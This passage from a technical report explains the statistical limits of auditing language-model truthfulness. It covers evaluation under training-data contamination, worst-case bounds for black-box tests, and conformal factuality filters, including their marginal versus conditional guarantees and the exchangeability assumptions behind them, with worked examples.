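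What she can conclude depends on how often the same questions recur. Talwar calls a distribution *amenable* if a short list of questions accounts for most of it. Formally, a(t) is an upper bound on the share of the distribution left out by the best list of at most t questions, and the distribution is amenable if a(t) approaches zero as t grows. Any distribution over written questions is amenable in principle, because one could list every possible question, so in practice her conclusions depend on how quickly a(t) falls.

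Talwar's main example is a power law, in which the question ranked i in popularity makes up a share of what users ask proportional to 1/i^θ. For θ above 1, a list of the t most common questions leaves out at most 1/t^(θ − 1) of what users ask. By this formula, leaving out no more than 1% requires 100 questions when θ is 2, 10,000 when θ is 1.5, and 10^20 when θ is 1.1. Single words are a favourable case, because they repeat far more often than whole questions do. In a collection of Reddit posts that Talwar cites, 1,000 words accounted for nearly three quarters of all word occurrences and 100,000 for nearly 99%.

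The positive result is that evaluation works on amenable distributions even if the developer has seen everything. The evaluator records the model's answers to the questions in one part of the sample, then uses a second part to estimate how common those questions are. She counts any new question in the second part as a wrong answer. Memorisation is harmless here, because a model that has memorised the right answers to common questions will also give them to users. In Talwar's example, users of a transit agency's chatbot will often ask what a monthly pass costs, so the test should include that question even if it appears all over the training data. Removing it as contaminated would make the test less accurate.

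This approach can require an enormous sample. Suppose 1,000 questions make up the whole distribution and each has one correct answer. By Talwar's formula, about 93 million draws are enough to estimate the error rate to within three points with 90% confidence. With fresh questions, a standard bound needs only about 1,700. More are needed here because the developer has seen the sample and can place the model's errors on questions that happen to be rarer in the sample than in reality. Talwar proves that the number of draws must grow with the number of distinct questions, so a better method could not avoid this growth.

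An evaluator can also estimate from the sample how concentrated the distribution of questions is, so she doesn't need to know this in advance. Talwar shows how to turn the estimate into an upper bound on the error rate that is valid for any distribution. If the questions are very varied, the bound will be too high to be useful.

The negative result covers that situation. Two models could give identical answers to every question in the sample, even if one is right about everything else and the other is wrong. An evaluator would have to give both the same estimate, which would be off by at least half the share of questions outside the sample for at least one of them. If the exact questions in a test make up 2% of what users ask, her estimate could be off by 49 percentage points. This is the interval from the start of this discussion of coverage, except that ρ now includes every question not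 in the test, even if it shares a topic with one that is.

Talwar also considers an evaluator who can ask the model new questions without knowing the correct answers. This helps when the correct answers follow a known mathematical rule, because the evaluator can then check the model's answers against one another. Talwar's examples are functions of strings of zeros and ones. No such rule relates the correct dose of one medicine to the doses of others, so the method seems to offer little for factual questions.

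The negative result depends on what Talwar calls a "very adversarial learner", and a real developer is unlikely to build a model that fails on everything outside the test. The paper also assumes that the population of questions stays fixed. An auditor can make the ordinary confidence bounds apply again by using fresh questions with answers that the developer has not seen.

### Two models that look the same in the test

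Even with fresh questions, a test's result can be wrong if the test includes some kind of question but rarely draws it. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives a lower bound on the resulting error, again by comparing two models.

Suppose that one in every 5,000 questions in the adult dosage pool is about children, included by mistake, and that one in five questions in deployment is about children's doses. Model A answers all the questions about children correctly, model B answers them all falsely, and the two agree on everything else. Strictly speaking, coverage of these questions is complete, because the auditor could have drawn one.

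But the chance that 500 random questions include none about children is (1 − 0.0002)^500, or about 90.5%. When that happens, the auditor sees the same answers from both models and has to report the same estimate for both. Their deployment error rates differ by 20 points, so her estimate is off by at least 10 points on average across the two. Multiplying by 90.5% gives an expected error of at least 9.0 points for one of the models, however she analyses her data.

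Srivastava's theorem is more general and somewhat weaker. It states that for at least one of the models, the expected error is no less than

(δ × L / 4) × (1 − ε)^m,

where m is the number of test questions, ε is how often the test draws the kind of question on which the models differ, δ is how common that kind is in deployment, and L is the difference between the models' error rates on it. With m = 500, ε = 0.0002, δ = 0.2 and L = 1, this comes to 0.05 × 0.905, or about 4.5 points of unavoidable expected error. The result is half of the 9.0 above because the proof counts only cases in which the estimate falls on the wrong side of the midpoint, and ignores the rest of the error.

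A larger sample helps here, unlike when the test cannot draw the question at all, but the auditor would need about 15,000 questions for a 95% chance of drawing even one about children. It would take much less work to find in the logs that a fifth of users' questions concern children, and to ask the assistant some of those.

Srivastava's paper is a single-author preprint, although this part of it is simple enough to check by hand. The result is a worst case. It shows that a model like B could pass the audit, but not how common such models are.

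### Whether real models are worst cases

A reasonable objection to all these limits is that nobody expects a real assistant to behave like model B. The same training produces its answers on every topic, so a model that is right about 97% of adult doses is unlikely to be wrong about every child's dose. Srivastava accepts that the bounds do not imply typical models behave this way. On this view, the ceiling of 23.7% in the dosage example is far too pessimistic, because it is calculated as if every untested answer were false.

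The objection is probably right about the extreme case, but a certificate has to include a specific limit on the error rate, and "less than 100%" is too weak. In the dosage example, the company can claim an error rate below 5% only if the assistant errs on no more than 6.7% of the untested questions. The assistant could easily err more often than that without approaching the extreme case, especially if its developer had worked hard on dosage questions and neglected tenancy law.

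To support a limit of this kind, researchers would have to test many models on both a narrow set of topics and random samples of what users ask, and record how far the two error rates differ. Someone other than the developers should choose which topics to leave out. The study should include models tuned for the tested topics, since developers who want a certificate have a reason to tune for them. The limit would have to hold for nearly all of the models, because a certificate covers one model and an average could hide those that exceed the limit. Evidence that truthfulness in one domain predicts truthfulness in another would help, but a correlation alone does not show how high the error rate on untested questions can go.

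An error-free result on the test does not replace this evidence. In a September 2026 note on its alignment tests for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI warned that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". The same is true of an audit that finds no false answers. With no errors in 500 dosage questions, the upper bound on e, the error rate on questions the test covers, falls to 0.6%. But if ρ, the share of users' questions outside the test, is 20%, the ceiling on the error rate for the whole service is still 20.5%.

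## How conformal factuality works and what it promises

Unlike the bounds discussed so far, conformal factuality changes the assistant's answers. It deletes doubtful claims until everything left is true with a chosen probability. Mohri and Hashimoto introduced the method in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (2024). It builds on *conformal prediction*, a family of statistical techniques from the late 1990s that can be used without knowing how a model works. The company has to supply a *calibration set*, a collection of questions for which a grader has checked every claim in the assistant's answers.

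### From claims to a cutoff

Suppose that the assistant now writes longer explanations of medicines, and that about a third of them contain a false claim. The company wants no more than 10% of the answers that reach users to contain one. Call this target error rate α. The company then takes these steps:

1. A language model splits each calibration answer into separate claims.
2. A scoring function gives each claim a number, with higher numbers for claims that seem more likely to be true.
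3. The grader marks each claim as true or false.
4. For each question, the company records the highest score of any false claim. This is the question's *safe threshold*, because keeping only the claims that score above it leaves a wholly true answer. If an answer has no false claims, its safe threshold lies below every score.
5. The company sorts the n safe thresholds from lowest to highest and takes number ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the *cutoff*. The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.
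6. When a user asks a new question, the system splits and scores the answer in the same way, deletes every claim that does not score above the cutoff, and merges the rest into prose.

For example, one calibration answer might contain three true claims, scored 0.92, 0.85 and 0.40, and one false claim, scored 0.55. Its safe threshold is 0.55, and a filter set at that level would also delete the true claim that scored 0.40.

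With 50 calibration questions and α = 0.1, (n + 1)(1 − α) is 45.9, so the cutoff is the 46th lowest threshold. Suppose the five highest thresholds are 0.64, 0.69, 0.73, 0.81 and 0.90, which makes the cutoff 0.64. A user asks how to take a certain medicine, and the assistant's answer makes five claims: take one 20 mg tablet a day (score 0.96), swallow it whole (0.88), avoid grapefruit juice (0.78), expect an effect within two hours (0.61), and the medicine first went on sale in 1994 (0.35). The filter keeps the first three claims, even if the one about grapefruit juice is false, and deletes the other two, although the one about two hours may well be true.

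Mohri and Hashimoto tried several ways of scoring claims. One was to ask GPT-4 how confident it was in each claim. Another, which gave particularly promising results, was to generate five more answers to the same question and count how many supported the claim. The guarantee holds for any scoring function, even one that assigns random numbers, but a poor one gives high scores to some false claims, which raises the cutoff and removes more true claims. *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (2025) notes that the usefulness of the filtered answers also depends on how many false claims the model makes before filtering.

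### An answer as a set of possible truths

Conformal prediction usually produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. A forecaster might use it to say that tomorrow's temperature will be between 14 and 19 degrees. Listing a set works badly for open-ended text because there are far too many possible answers. Mohri and Hashimoto avoid this problem by treating a single answer as a description of a set.

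One statement *entails* another if the second must be true whenever the first is. The *entailment set* of an answer y, written E(y), contains every statement that entails y. In their example, someone asks where Abraham Lincoln was born, and the reference answer is Sinking Spring Farm in Hodgenville, Kentucky. The entailment set of "in Kentucky" includes every statement that places his birth somewhere in Kentucky, and the reference is one of them. The entailment set of "in Idaho" does not include the reference. If y* is the reference, then

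y* entails y exactly when y* ∈ E(y).

The left side means that the answer is correct, and the right side means that the set contains the truth. Both describe the same event, so if a method ensures that E(y) contains the truth with 90% probability, the answer is correct with 90% probability.

Deleting a claim makes the entailment set larger, because a statement then has fewer claims to support. An empty answer makes no claims, so every statement entails it and its entailment set contains every statement. A high enough cutoff therefore always makes an answer correct, whatever the model wrote.

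### Why the guarantee holds

The new question also has a safe threshold, but nobody knows it because nobody has graded the answer. If the 50 calibration questions and the new one are exchangeable, every order is equally probable, so the new threshold is equally likely to take any of the 51 places when all the thresholds are sorted.

If the new threshold takes one of the lowest 46 places, at most 45 calibration thresholds lie below it, so it is no higher than the 46th, which is the cutoff. In any higher place, it is above the cutoff because at least 46 calibration thresholds lie below it. The probability that the new threshold is at or below the cutoff is therefore 46/51, or 90.2%. When it is, no false claim in the new answer scores above the cutoff, so the filter deletes them all.

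For n calibration questions, with k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, the same argument gives

P(filtered answer is wholly true) = k / (n + 1) ≥ 1 − α.

Rounding up adds less than 1/(n + 1), so the method overshoots its target by less than two percentage points when n is 50.

The proof works for any language model, any topic and scores of any quality, but it requires treating all 51 questions alike. The company therefore has to choose a scoring function before it uses the calibration labels. In a related exercise in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024), readers have to explain why the guarantee can fail if someone compares two models on the calibration data and then uses the better one.

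The 90.2% figure is exact only if no two thresholds are equal. Ties can make the probability higher, and they are common when a model is usually right, because all answers without a false claim share the lowest threshold. In the original dosage audit, 485 of the 500 answers had no false claim. If the company calibrated on those 500 questions with a target of 90%, the cutoff would be the 451st threshold. That is one of the 485 tied at the lowest value, so the filter would delete nothing, and about 97% of answers would be true, as before. For a target of 99%, the cutoff would be the 496th threshold, and the filter would start deleting claims.

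### How high the target can go

The formula asks for the kth lowest of n thresholds, so k cannot be larger than n. This requires

1 − α ≤ n / (n + 1).

With 50 calibration questions, the highest target that a finite cutoff can guarantee is 50/51, or about 98%. For higher targets, Angelopoulos and colleagues follow the convention of setting the cutoff to infinity, which in conformal factuality deletes every claim from every answer. The guarantee still holds, but only because an empty answer contains no false claims.

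The table applies four targets to the invented answer about the medicine.

| Target | Threshold used as cutoff | Cutoff | Claims that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 46th of 50 | 0.64 | Dose, swallow whole, avoid grapefruit juice |
| 95% | 49th of 50 | 0.81 | Dose, swallow whole |
| 98% | 50th of 50 | 0.90 | Dose |
| 99% | None (formula asks for the 51st) | Infinite | None |

A 99% target requires at least 99 calibration questions, and a 99.9% target requires at least 999. At these minimum sizes, the cutoff is the highest threshold in the calibration set. If the scoring function gave just one false claim among the 999 answers a score of 0.97, the filter would delete every claim scoring 0.97 or less from every future answer. A larger calibration set would make the cutoff less sensitive to a single claim.

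### The original experiments

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on answers that GPT-4 wrote around the end of 2023. They took 50 inputs from each of three datasets, FActScore (requests for short biographies), Natural Questions (real queries to Google's search engine) and MATH (maths problems). They checked the claims themselves, using Google, because they had found extensive errors in crowd workers' labels in earlier studies.

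They first tested whether the filter met its targets. They randomly split each set of 50 into two halves, used one half to set the cutoff, and measured the share of filtered answers in the other half that were entirely true. Over 1,000 such splits, the average share was very close to the target. This is good evidence that the procedure works as designed, but little evidence that the guarantee would hold in real use, because a random split guarantees that the two halves are exchangeable.

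A second test compared the gain in truthfulness with the number of claims deleted. It set the cutoff for each answer using the other 49. The approximate results below are for frequency scoring, which counts how many of the extra answers support a claim.

| Dataset | Wholly true before filtering | Wholly true after filtering | Claims removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 25% | 80% | Half |
| Natural Questions | 75% | 90% | A quarter |
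| MATH | 75% | 90% | A tenth |

These figures are rough. A 75% rate measured on 50 answers has a standard error of about six percentage points, and the paper's introduction gives somewhat different results, including rates of 93% for Natural Questions and 95% for MATH after filtering. The proof applies to any model, but newer models make different mistakes, so a filter on a current assistant could delete a much larger or smaller share of its claims.

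With a target of 80%, most of the biographies lost about half of their claims. GPT-4's biography of the Romanian activist Zamfir Ralli-Arbore described his exile, his party and his work as a historian. The filter kept only the claims that he was a political activist from Bessarabia who was born in 1848 and died in 1933. In a maths problem that required adding three terms, GPT-4 got one of them wrong. The filter removed that step and the final answer, which left the user to finish the calculation.

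Mohri and Hashimoto also tried a weaker guarantee, under which an answer passes if at least a set share of its claims is true (70% for biographies). The filter then deleted fewer claims, but they considered the gains small. A company using this version could not present it as a limit on the error rate defined earlier, because an answer could pass with several false claims.

### One cutoff for every user

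The 90% in the guarantee is an average over both the new question and the draw of the calibration set. A company usually draws one calibration set, computes one cutoff and applies it to every user. The share of filtered answers that are wholly true is then fixed, and may be above or below 90%. Statisticians call this share the realised coverage, but coverage has another meaning here, so this report uses *realised rate*.

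It is possible to work out how much this rate varies if the calibration questions are independent draws from one population. Exchangeability alone is not enough. Replace each safe threshold with its percentile in the population, so that a threshold higher than 70% of all thresholds becomes 0.70. If there are no ties, the 50 calibration percentiles are then 50 random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. The realised rate is the percentile of the cutoff, which is the 46th lowest of those numbers. The kth lowest of n such numbers follows a known distribution,

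realised rate ~ Beta(k, n + 1 − k),

which is Beta(46, 5) in this example. *Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions* (2026) credits the result to Vovk (2012).

The average of Beta(46, 5) is 90.2%, as the guarantee requires, and its standard deviation is 4.1 percentage points. One calibration set in 20 gives a realised rate below 82.6%, and one in 20 gives a rate above 96.0%. The rate is below 90% for 43% of calibration sets. A company with a million filtered answers and a realised rate of 85% would send out 150,000 answers with a false claim instead of the 100,000 it had planned for, and the guarantee would still hold. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) notes more generally that the guarantee controls only the mean of the distribution, while the lower tail determines how often a calibration set gives a rate well below the target.

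Mohri and Hashimoto saw this variation in their own experiments, where the share of true answers had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the random splits. Some of that came from measuring the share on only 25 answers. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) gives a formula that combines this source of variation with the choice of calibration questions. With 25 questions in each half and no ties, the formula implies a standard deviation of about 7 points at a 90% target and 11 points at an 80% target, so 9 points is about what one would expect. Roughly half of the variance comes from the choice of calibration questions.

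The realised rate varies less with more calibration questions. At a 90% target, its standard deviation is about 1.3 percentage points with 500 questions and 0.4 with 5,000.

A company can also choose a stricter cutoff so that a bad calibration set is unlikely to bring the realised rate below its target. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe this correction for independent data. With 50 questions, the 49th threshold has a 3.4% chance of giving a realised rate below 90%. In the table above, this is the cutoff for a 95% target, and it removes the warning about grapefruit juice from the answer.

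The correction also explains why conformal factuality can set a 99.9% target with 999 questions, while an auditor needs 2,995 answers without an error to certify an error rate of 0.1% with 95% confidence. With 999 questions, the chance that the realised rate is below 99.9% is 0.999^999, or about 37%. To reduce that chance to 5%, the company would need 2,995 questions, the same number as the auditor. The numbers match because the cutoff is the highest threshold, so the filtered calibration answers contain no false claims, just as the auditor's sample contains no errors.

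### Answers that are true and no help

An answer counts as true if the filter deletes all its claims. When that happened with biographies, Mohri and Hashimoto had GPT-4 reply that it did not know enough to answer fully. Reports of the 90% figure should therefore include the share of answers emptied this way, just as an ordinary test should report its abstention rate. They should also include the share of claims that the filter deletes.

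An answer that keeps some of its claims can also be unhelpful. In Mohri and Hashimoto's experiments, GPT-4 listed four people called John Estes, and the filter kept only the blues musician. A user who wanted the American football player would learn nothing about him. Losing the grapefruit warning is more serious, because the remaining advice, though true, is less safe to follow. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) likewise criticises definitions of correctness based on entailment because they may accept incomplete or misleading answers.

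Deleting claims one at a time damages arguments especially easily. In *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025) show a solution to a problem about points on a line in which the original filter deleted the second step but kept the third, which referred to it. Their alternative records how the steps depend on each other and keeps a step only if it also keeps the steps that support it. On maths problems, this method reached 90% correctness under their stricter definition and kept at least 80% of the original claims. They do not require an answer to be relevant to the question, because the models they studied consistently produced attempts at a relevant answer.

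The last step of the method, merging the surviving claims into prose, can also add errors. Mohri and Hashimoto used GPT-4 for this step, and any false claim it adds will reach the user. Their usual calculation assumes that merging neither adds nor removes claims. A company could show users the list of claims along with the prose, as Mohri and Hashimoto suggest, or have the grader judge the merged text during calibration, which takes more work.

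### True according to the grader

The proof takes the grader's labels as given, so "wholly true" means that the grader would accept every remaining claim. Mohri and Hashimoto say that the guarantee works with any definition of entailment, whether the judge is an expert, a crowd worker or an automated fact checker. They sorted claims into factual, subjective, unverifiable and false, and counted the subjective ones as true, so a filtered answer could call a medicine pleasant to take and still count as wholly true.

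The choice of reference also affects what is guaranteed. The reference can be a set of Wikipedia pages or everything that a Google search would find. If it is a single document, the guarantee is that the output is faithful to that document, not that it is true.

A lenient grader makes the promise weaker. If it overlooks false claims in the calibration answers, it records safe thresholds that are too low, and the cutoff may then be too low as well. In terms of real truth,

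P(filtered answer is really true) ≥ (1 − α) − P(grader would accept it, but it is false).

If a grader would wrongly accept 5% of all filtered answers, the guarantee at α = 0.1 falls from 90% to 85%. Some automatic graders do far worse, as Llama-3-8B did in the study by Valjakka and colleagues.

### The model behind the filter

The guarantee covers the filtered answers, not the language model that wrote them. Only about a quarter of GPT-4's biographies were wholly true, yet the same model with a filter could meet an 80% target. A model that got everything wrong could also meet it if the filter left most of its answers empty. A company that offers the model to another business without the filter cannot pass on the guarantee.

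The calibration labels contain some information about the unfiltered model. If 17 of the 50 original answers contained a false claim, and the questions were drawn independently, the exact binomial method puts the model's unfiltered error rate at no more than about 47% with 95% confidence. This bound and the 90% guarantee come from the same 50 questions, and both apply to the average over the population those questions were drawn from. Neither shows how the assistant performs on a particular topic or what will happen if users start to ask different questions.

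## Why an average guarantee does not cover each topic

The guarantee of conformal factuality is a *marginal guarantee*, which means that it holds on average over all questions and not for each kind of question. Suppose that 80% of users' questions ask for biographies and 20% ask about dosages. After filtering, 97.5% of the biographies are wholly true, but only 60% of the dosage answers are. The overall rate is

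0.8 × 97.5% + 0.2 × 60% = 78% + 12% = 90%,

so the assistant exactly meets a 90% target.

Now a hospital buys the assistant, and its staff ask only about dosages. Four in ten of the answers they receive contain a false claim. The model, filter and cutoff have not changed, and the 90% figure is still correct for the population the company calibrated on. A *conditional guarantee*, which holds within each stated group of questions or for each question, would have ruled out this error rate.

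Such a gap can arise because the filter applies one cutoff to every topic. The model might repeat an outdated dose in all of its extra answers, so frequency scoring would give the false dose a high score. Its mistakes about people's lives might vary more from answer to answer and so score lower. A cutoff that removes nearly all the false biographical claims could then let many false doses through.

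The smaller a group is, the worse its results can be. If the overall error rate is α and a group makes up a share s of the questions, the group's error rate can be as high as α/s. With α at 10% and dosage questions making up 20% of the total, up to half of the dosage answers could contain a false claim. If dosage questions made up 10% or less, every dosage answer could contain one. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who predicts how far a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. Her predictions could be right for 95% of patients overall and for none of those under 25.

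### Why no filter can protect every question

The strongest conditional guarantee would apply to each question separately:

P(filtered answer is wholly true, given that the question is x) ≥ 1 − α, for almost every x.

It would also hold for any population of questions and answers. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) and *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (Lei and Wasserman, 2012) proved that no useful method can achieve this when each question has probability zero, as it does if questions vary continuously. In Vovk's version, a method that predicts a number must give an infinitely wide range with probability at least 1 − α. A method that picks from a list of labels must include each label with at least that probability, however implausible the label is.

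Like the earlier argument about models A and B, the proof compares two cases that the data cannot separate. Here is the same reasoning for a filter with α at 10%:

1. Suppose that a filter meets the guarantee for every question in every population. Suppose also that, for some set of questions, it leaves at least one claim in the answer 15% of the time.
2. No single question has positive probability, so we can pick a part of that set so rare that the calibration questions almost certainly include none of it.
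3. Imagine a second population that is identical except that every claim in the answers to these rare questions is false.
4. Calibration sets from the two populations would almost always look the same. The filter would therefore behave in the same way and still leave a claim in about 15% of these answers.
5. In the second population, all of those claims are false. The filter fails on these questions about 15% of the time, which contradicts the guarantee.

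The same contradiction follows for any figure above 10%, so for almost all such questions the filter must return an empty answer at least 90% of the time. A filter that emptied each answer with 90% probability, and otherwise left it unchanged, would satisfy the guarantee without using the question.

Written questions are not continuous, and some recur. Vovk makes an exception for any question with positive probability, because a method can calibrate on repeated copies of it. This could work for very common questions, but not for most others. Suppose one question makes up 1 in 100,000 of what users ask, and the company has 1,000 calibration questions. There is a 99% chance that none of them is that question. By the argument above, the filter can then leave a claim in the answer at most about 11% of the time.

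If similar questions had similar error rates, the company could get a stronger guarantee by calibrating each question on its neighbours. Lei and Wasserman show that, under smoothness conditions of this kind, their method approaches a conditional guarantee as the sample grows. Such conditions are doubtful for factual questions, because two questions about a medicine may differ only in the words "adult" and "child", and the model may give the right dose for one but not the other.

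Barber and colleagues considered the weaker aim of protecting every group that makes up at least a share δ of the population, without naming the groups. One way is to lower the overall error rate to α × δ. If α is 10% and δ is 20%, the overall error rate must be 2%, which means a 98% target. Even if all the errors fell in one group with a fifth of the questions, that group's error rate would be 2% / 20%, or 10%. Barber and colleagues proved that, for continuous data, essentially no method can provide this protection with narrower predictions on average. To protect groups as small as 1%, the company would need a 99.9% target, and the filter would probably delete most of what the assistant writes.

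### Calibrating each group separately

The company can do better if it names the groups in advance. It can sort its calibration questions into biographies and dosage questions and compute a separate cutoff for each group. Vovk proved that the error rate within each group is then at most α, provided that the calibration questions and the new one are exchangeable. This bound holds exactly for any sample size, although the error rate is still an average over possible calibration sets. Lei and Wasserman explain that the impossibility result does not apply here because a group with positive probability supplies repeated observations.

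Vovk tried this on 4,601 emails, using 999 for calibration and a target error rate of 5%. The program could label each message genuine, spam, both or neither, and it made an error if it left out the true label. The table gives average error rates over eight random splits of the data.

| Calibration | Genuine email | Spam | All messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cutoff | 3.6% | 9.1% | 5.8% |
| A cutoff for each label | 5.1% | 5.2% | 5.1% |

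Separate calibration raised the error rate for genuine email, because a single cutoff had kept it lower than the target required. Similarly, separate cutoffs at a 90% target could bring the assistant's biographies down from 97.5% to about 90%. A company can avoid this by setting a stricter target for some groups, an option Vovk also mentions.

A guarantee for each group requires a separate calibration set for each group. Nine questions are enough to compute a cutoff for a 90% target, but one calibration set of that size in 20 gives a realised rate below 72% in that group, if the draws are independent and there are no ties. Vovk suggests keeping the typical group from falling below about 100 questions. At that size, the standard deviation of the realised rate is about 3 percentage points, and one calibration set in 20 gives a rate below about 85%. A company with 30 groups would have to grade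 3,000 answers, and there would still be a 79% chance that at least one group had a rate below about 85%.

A random sample must also be large to include enough questions from a small group. If one question in 100 concerns insulin, the company would need about 10,000 random questions to collect 100 about insulin. It can save work by drawing insulin questions directly, because the guarantee for that group depends only on exchangeability within the group.

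Groups can also overlap. A question about an elderly patient's blood thinner belongs to one group by age and another by medicine. Barber and colleagues compute a cutoff for each group and apply the strictest one among the groups the question belongs to. This method works for any collection of groups, but if the collection is too complex for the size of the calibration set, the method may do no better than a stricter overall target.

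The guarantee within a group is still an average. If rare medicines made up a tenth of the dosage group, the group would meet a 90% target even if 95% of answers about common medicines were wholly true and only 45% of answers about rare ones were.

### A cutoff that depends on the question

Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, use a more flexible approach. They start from the fact that a guarantee of exactly 1 − α for every question is equivalent to

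average of f(x) × (T − (1 − α)) = 0, for every function f,

where T is 1 if the filtered answer to question x is wholly true and 0 if it is not. Each function f gives some questions more weight than others. Since no useful method can satisfy the equation for every f, Cherian and colleagues require it only for weighted sums of a fixed list of features. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) describes the impossibility result as "partially bypassed" by conditions of this type.

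A feature can indicate whether a question belongs to a group, with the value 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. If the list contains one such feature for each group, the equation means that exactly a fraction 1 − α of the answers in each group are wholly true, even if the groups overlap. A feature can also be a quantity, such as the length of the question.

Cherian and colleagues find the cutoff with *quantile regression*, which here uses a question's features to estimate a level that its safe threshold will stay below with 90% probability. To treat the new question like the calibration questions, they include it in the fit and try different values for its unknown threshold. The guarantee is exact for the listed features if the questions are exchangeable and the method adds a small random adjustment to the cutoff. Without the adjustment, the filter may delete slightly more than necessary.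 Like the original guarantee, this one is an average over possible calibration sets.

In one of their experiments, GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote biographies of 8,516 people with Wikipedia pages, and a language model checked the claims against passages from Wikipedia. With a single cutoff, the success rate varied with the number of views a person's page had received, and was substantially lower for people who were probably rare in the model's training data. The new method's success rate stayed close to its target at all levels of popularity because it deleted more claims about obscure people and fewer about famous ones.

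The features in this experiment were the number of page views, its square and its cube. The results are for bands of popularity, which were not among these features, so the guarantee for each band is only approximate. The experiment also counted an answer as a success if it contained no more than three false claims, which makes the result much weaker than a limit on the error rate.

On medical questions, Cherian and colleagues allowed no false claims. GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the answers and judged whether reference answers supported its claims. A language model had written some of the references, so the guarantee covers faithfulness to the references rather than truth. With frequency scoring and a 90% target, the filter kept 24% of the claims on average. A learned combination of four scores raised this to 39%.

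They then let the target vary from answer to answer, aiming to keep at least 70% of the claims. For a question about how often people need a shingles vaccine, a 90% target meant deleting nearly the whole answer, while a 63% target kept nearly all of it. Across the medical questions, the stated probabilities ranged from 50% to 85% and closely matched the observed success rates. On the biographies, the stated probability could rarely exceed 50% if no false claims were allowed. Users can use these figures to judge how far to trust each answer, but a company using this version could not advertise a 90% guarantee.

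### Guaranteeing one correct answer in a set

*Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (Ye, Pan and Li, 2026) applies the same kind of regression to a different guarantee. In its method, Conditional Factuality Control, the model writes several answers to each question, a second model scores them, and the system returns those that pass a threshold. The returned set counts as a success if it contains at least one correct answer. A set with one correct dose and four wrong ones would succeed, so this guarantee does not limit the share of false answers that users see.

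Under exchangeability, Ye and colleagues prove a success rate of at least 1 − α for any reweighting of the questions that the chosen features can express. The bound holds for a particular group only if group membership is one of those reweightings. They also give a version for the calibration set a company has actually drawn. With a chosen level of confidence, the success rate given that set is at least 1 − α. This version requires features of limited size, a penalty on large regression coefficients and a smooth distribution of scores for each question. The result, which Ye and colleagues call conditional, is conditional on the calibration set and averages over questions, so it does not guarantee that success rate for any particular group.

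They tested both versions on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with a target of 95%. The open model Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote up to five answers per problem, and the researchers sorted the problems into five groups by estimated difficulty.

| Method | Success overall | Success in the worst group | Answers returned per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold for all problems | 95.1% | 79.9% | 4.7 |
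| Threshold fitted to difficulty, no conformal correction | 94.9% | 88.5% | 4.0 |
| Conditional Factuality Control | 94.8% | 88.5% | 2.4 |
| Version for a given calibration set | 95.2% | 88.8% | 4.6 |
| Best-scoring answer only | 96.4% | 86.5% | 1.0 |

Letting the threshold vary with difficulty helped the worst group considerably but left it more than six points below the target. One reason may be that the guarantee does not apply exactly to the five groups, because the features were the difficulty score and its square. The lowest of five measured rates also tends to be low partly by chance.

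The conformal correction, which provides the guarantee, made almost no difference to the worst group on the maths problems. It helped more on simulated data with a 90% target, raising success in the worst group from 84.3% to 88.7%. Returning only the best-scoring answer did nearly as well on the maths problems, and users would not have had to choose between several answers.

The theorem also covers the full set of accepted answers, but Conditional Factuality Control tested a system that dropped any accepted answers after the best-scoring one to keep its sets small. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, that system's overall success rate was 76.2%, below the 80% target.

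### When an average is enough

A regulator concerned with total harm could object that an average is what she needs. The number of answers with a false claim depends only on the overall error rate and the number of answers. Separate guarantees for each topic require more grading and may leave that number unchanged. The objection is correct for a single service if its mix of questions is stable and its errors are about equally serious.

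However, the average applies to one mix of user questions. If dosage questions grew from a fifth of all questions to half, the assistant's error rate would rise from 10% to about 21%. A regulator who knew the error rate for each topic could calculate the new average by reweighting, but she could not do so from the 90% figure alone. If both topics met the 90% target, any mix of the two would meet it too.

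Total harm also depends on which answers are false. Only a fifth of the questions in the original mix are about dosages, but they account for 80% of the answers with a false claim. A wrong dose is more likely to hurt someone than a wrong date in a biography.

### Groups missing from the calibration set

None of these methods provides a useful guarantee for a group absent from the calibration population. Suppose the company calibrated on biographies and adult doses, and a tenant asks how much notice a landlord must give. If the company uses a separate cutoff for each topic, it has no safe thresholds for tenancy questions, so the cutoff for those questions is infinite and the filter deletes the whole answer.

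A regression on features such as question length can still produce a finite cutoff, because it extends the pattern from biographies and doses to tenancy law. But the proof requires the tenant's question to be exchangeable with the calibration questions, and the calibration population contains no questions like it. A stricter overall target does not help either, since it protects only groups that make up at least a share δ of the calibration population, and the share of tenancy questions is zero. The company has to grade some answers about tenancy before it can guarantee anything about the claims its filter leaves in.

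## How exchangeability fails in practice

Suppose the company has now graded enough answers on every topic its users ask about, including tenancy law. Its guarantee still depends on exchangeability, because the proof ranks the new question's safe threshold among those of the calibration questions. Anything that affects safe thresholds must therefore stay the same between calibration and service. The table lists eight such conditions, each with an ordinary change that would break it.

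| What must stay the same | A change that breaks it |
|---|---|
| The questions | A hospital starts using the assistant, and dosage questions grow from a fifth of the total to half |
| Their phrasing | The company adds voice input, and questions become longer and looser |
| The model version | The supplier replaces the model with a newer one |
| The decoding settings, which control how the model picks its words | An engineer makes the answers less random |
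| The claim splitter | A new splitter turns "one 20 mg tablet a day" into two claims with separate scores |
| The scorer | To save money, the company generates three extra answers for frequency scoring instead of five |
| The grader | A regulator checks the answers by a stricter standard than the company's grader used |
| The state of the world | A health agency lowers the maximum dose of a medicine |

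Six of the eight have nothing to do with what users type, so a company that watches only its users' questions would miss them.

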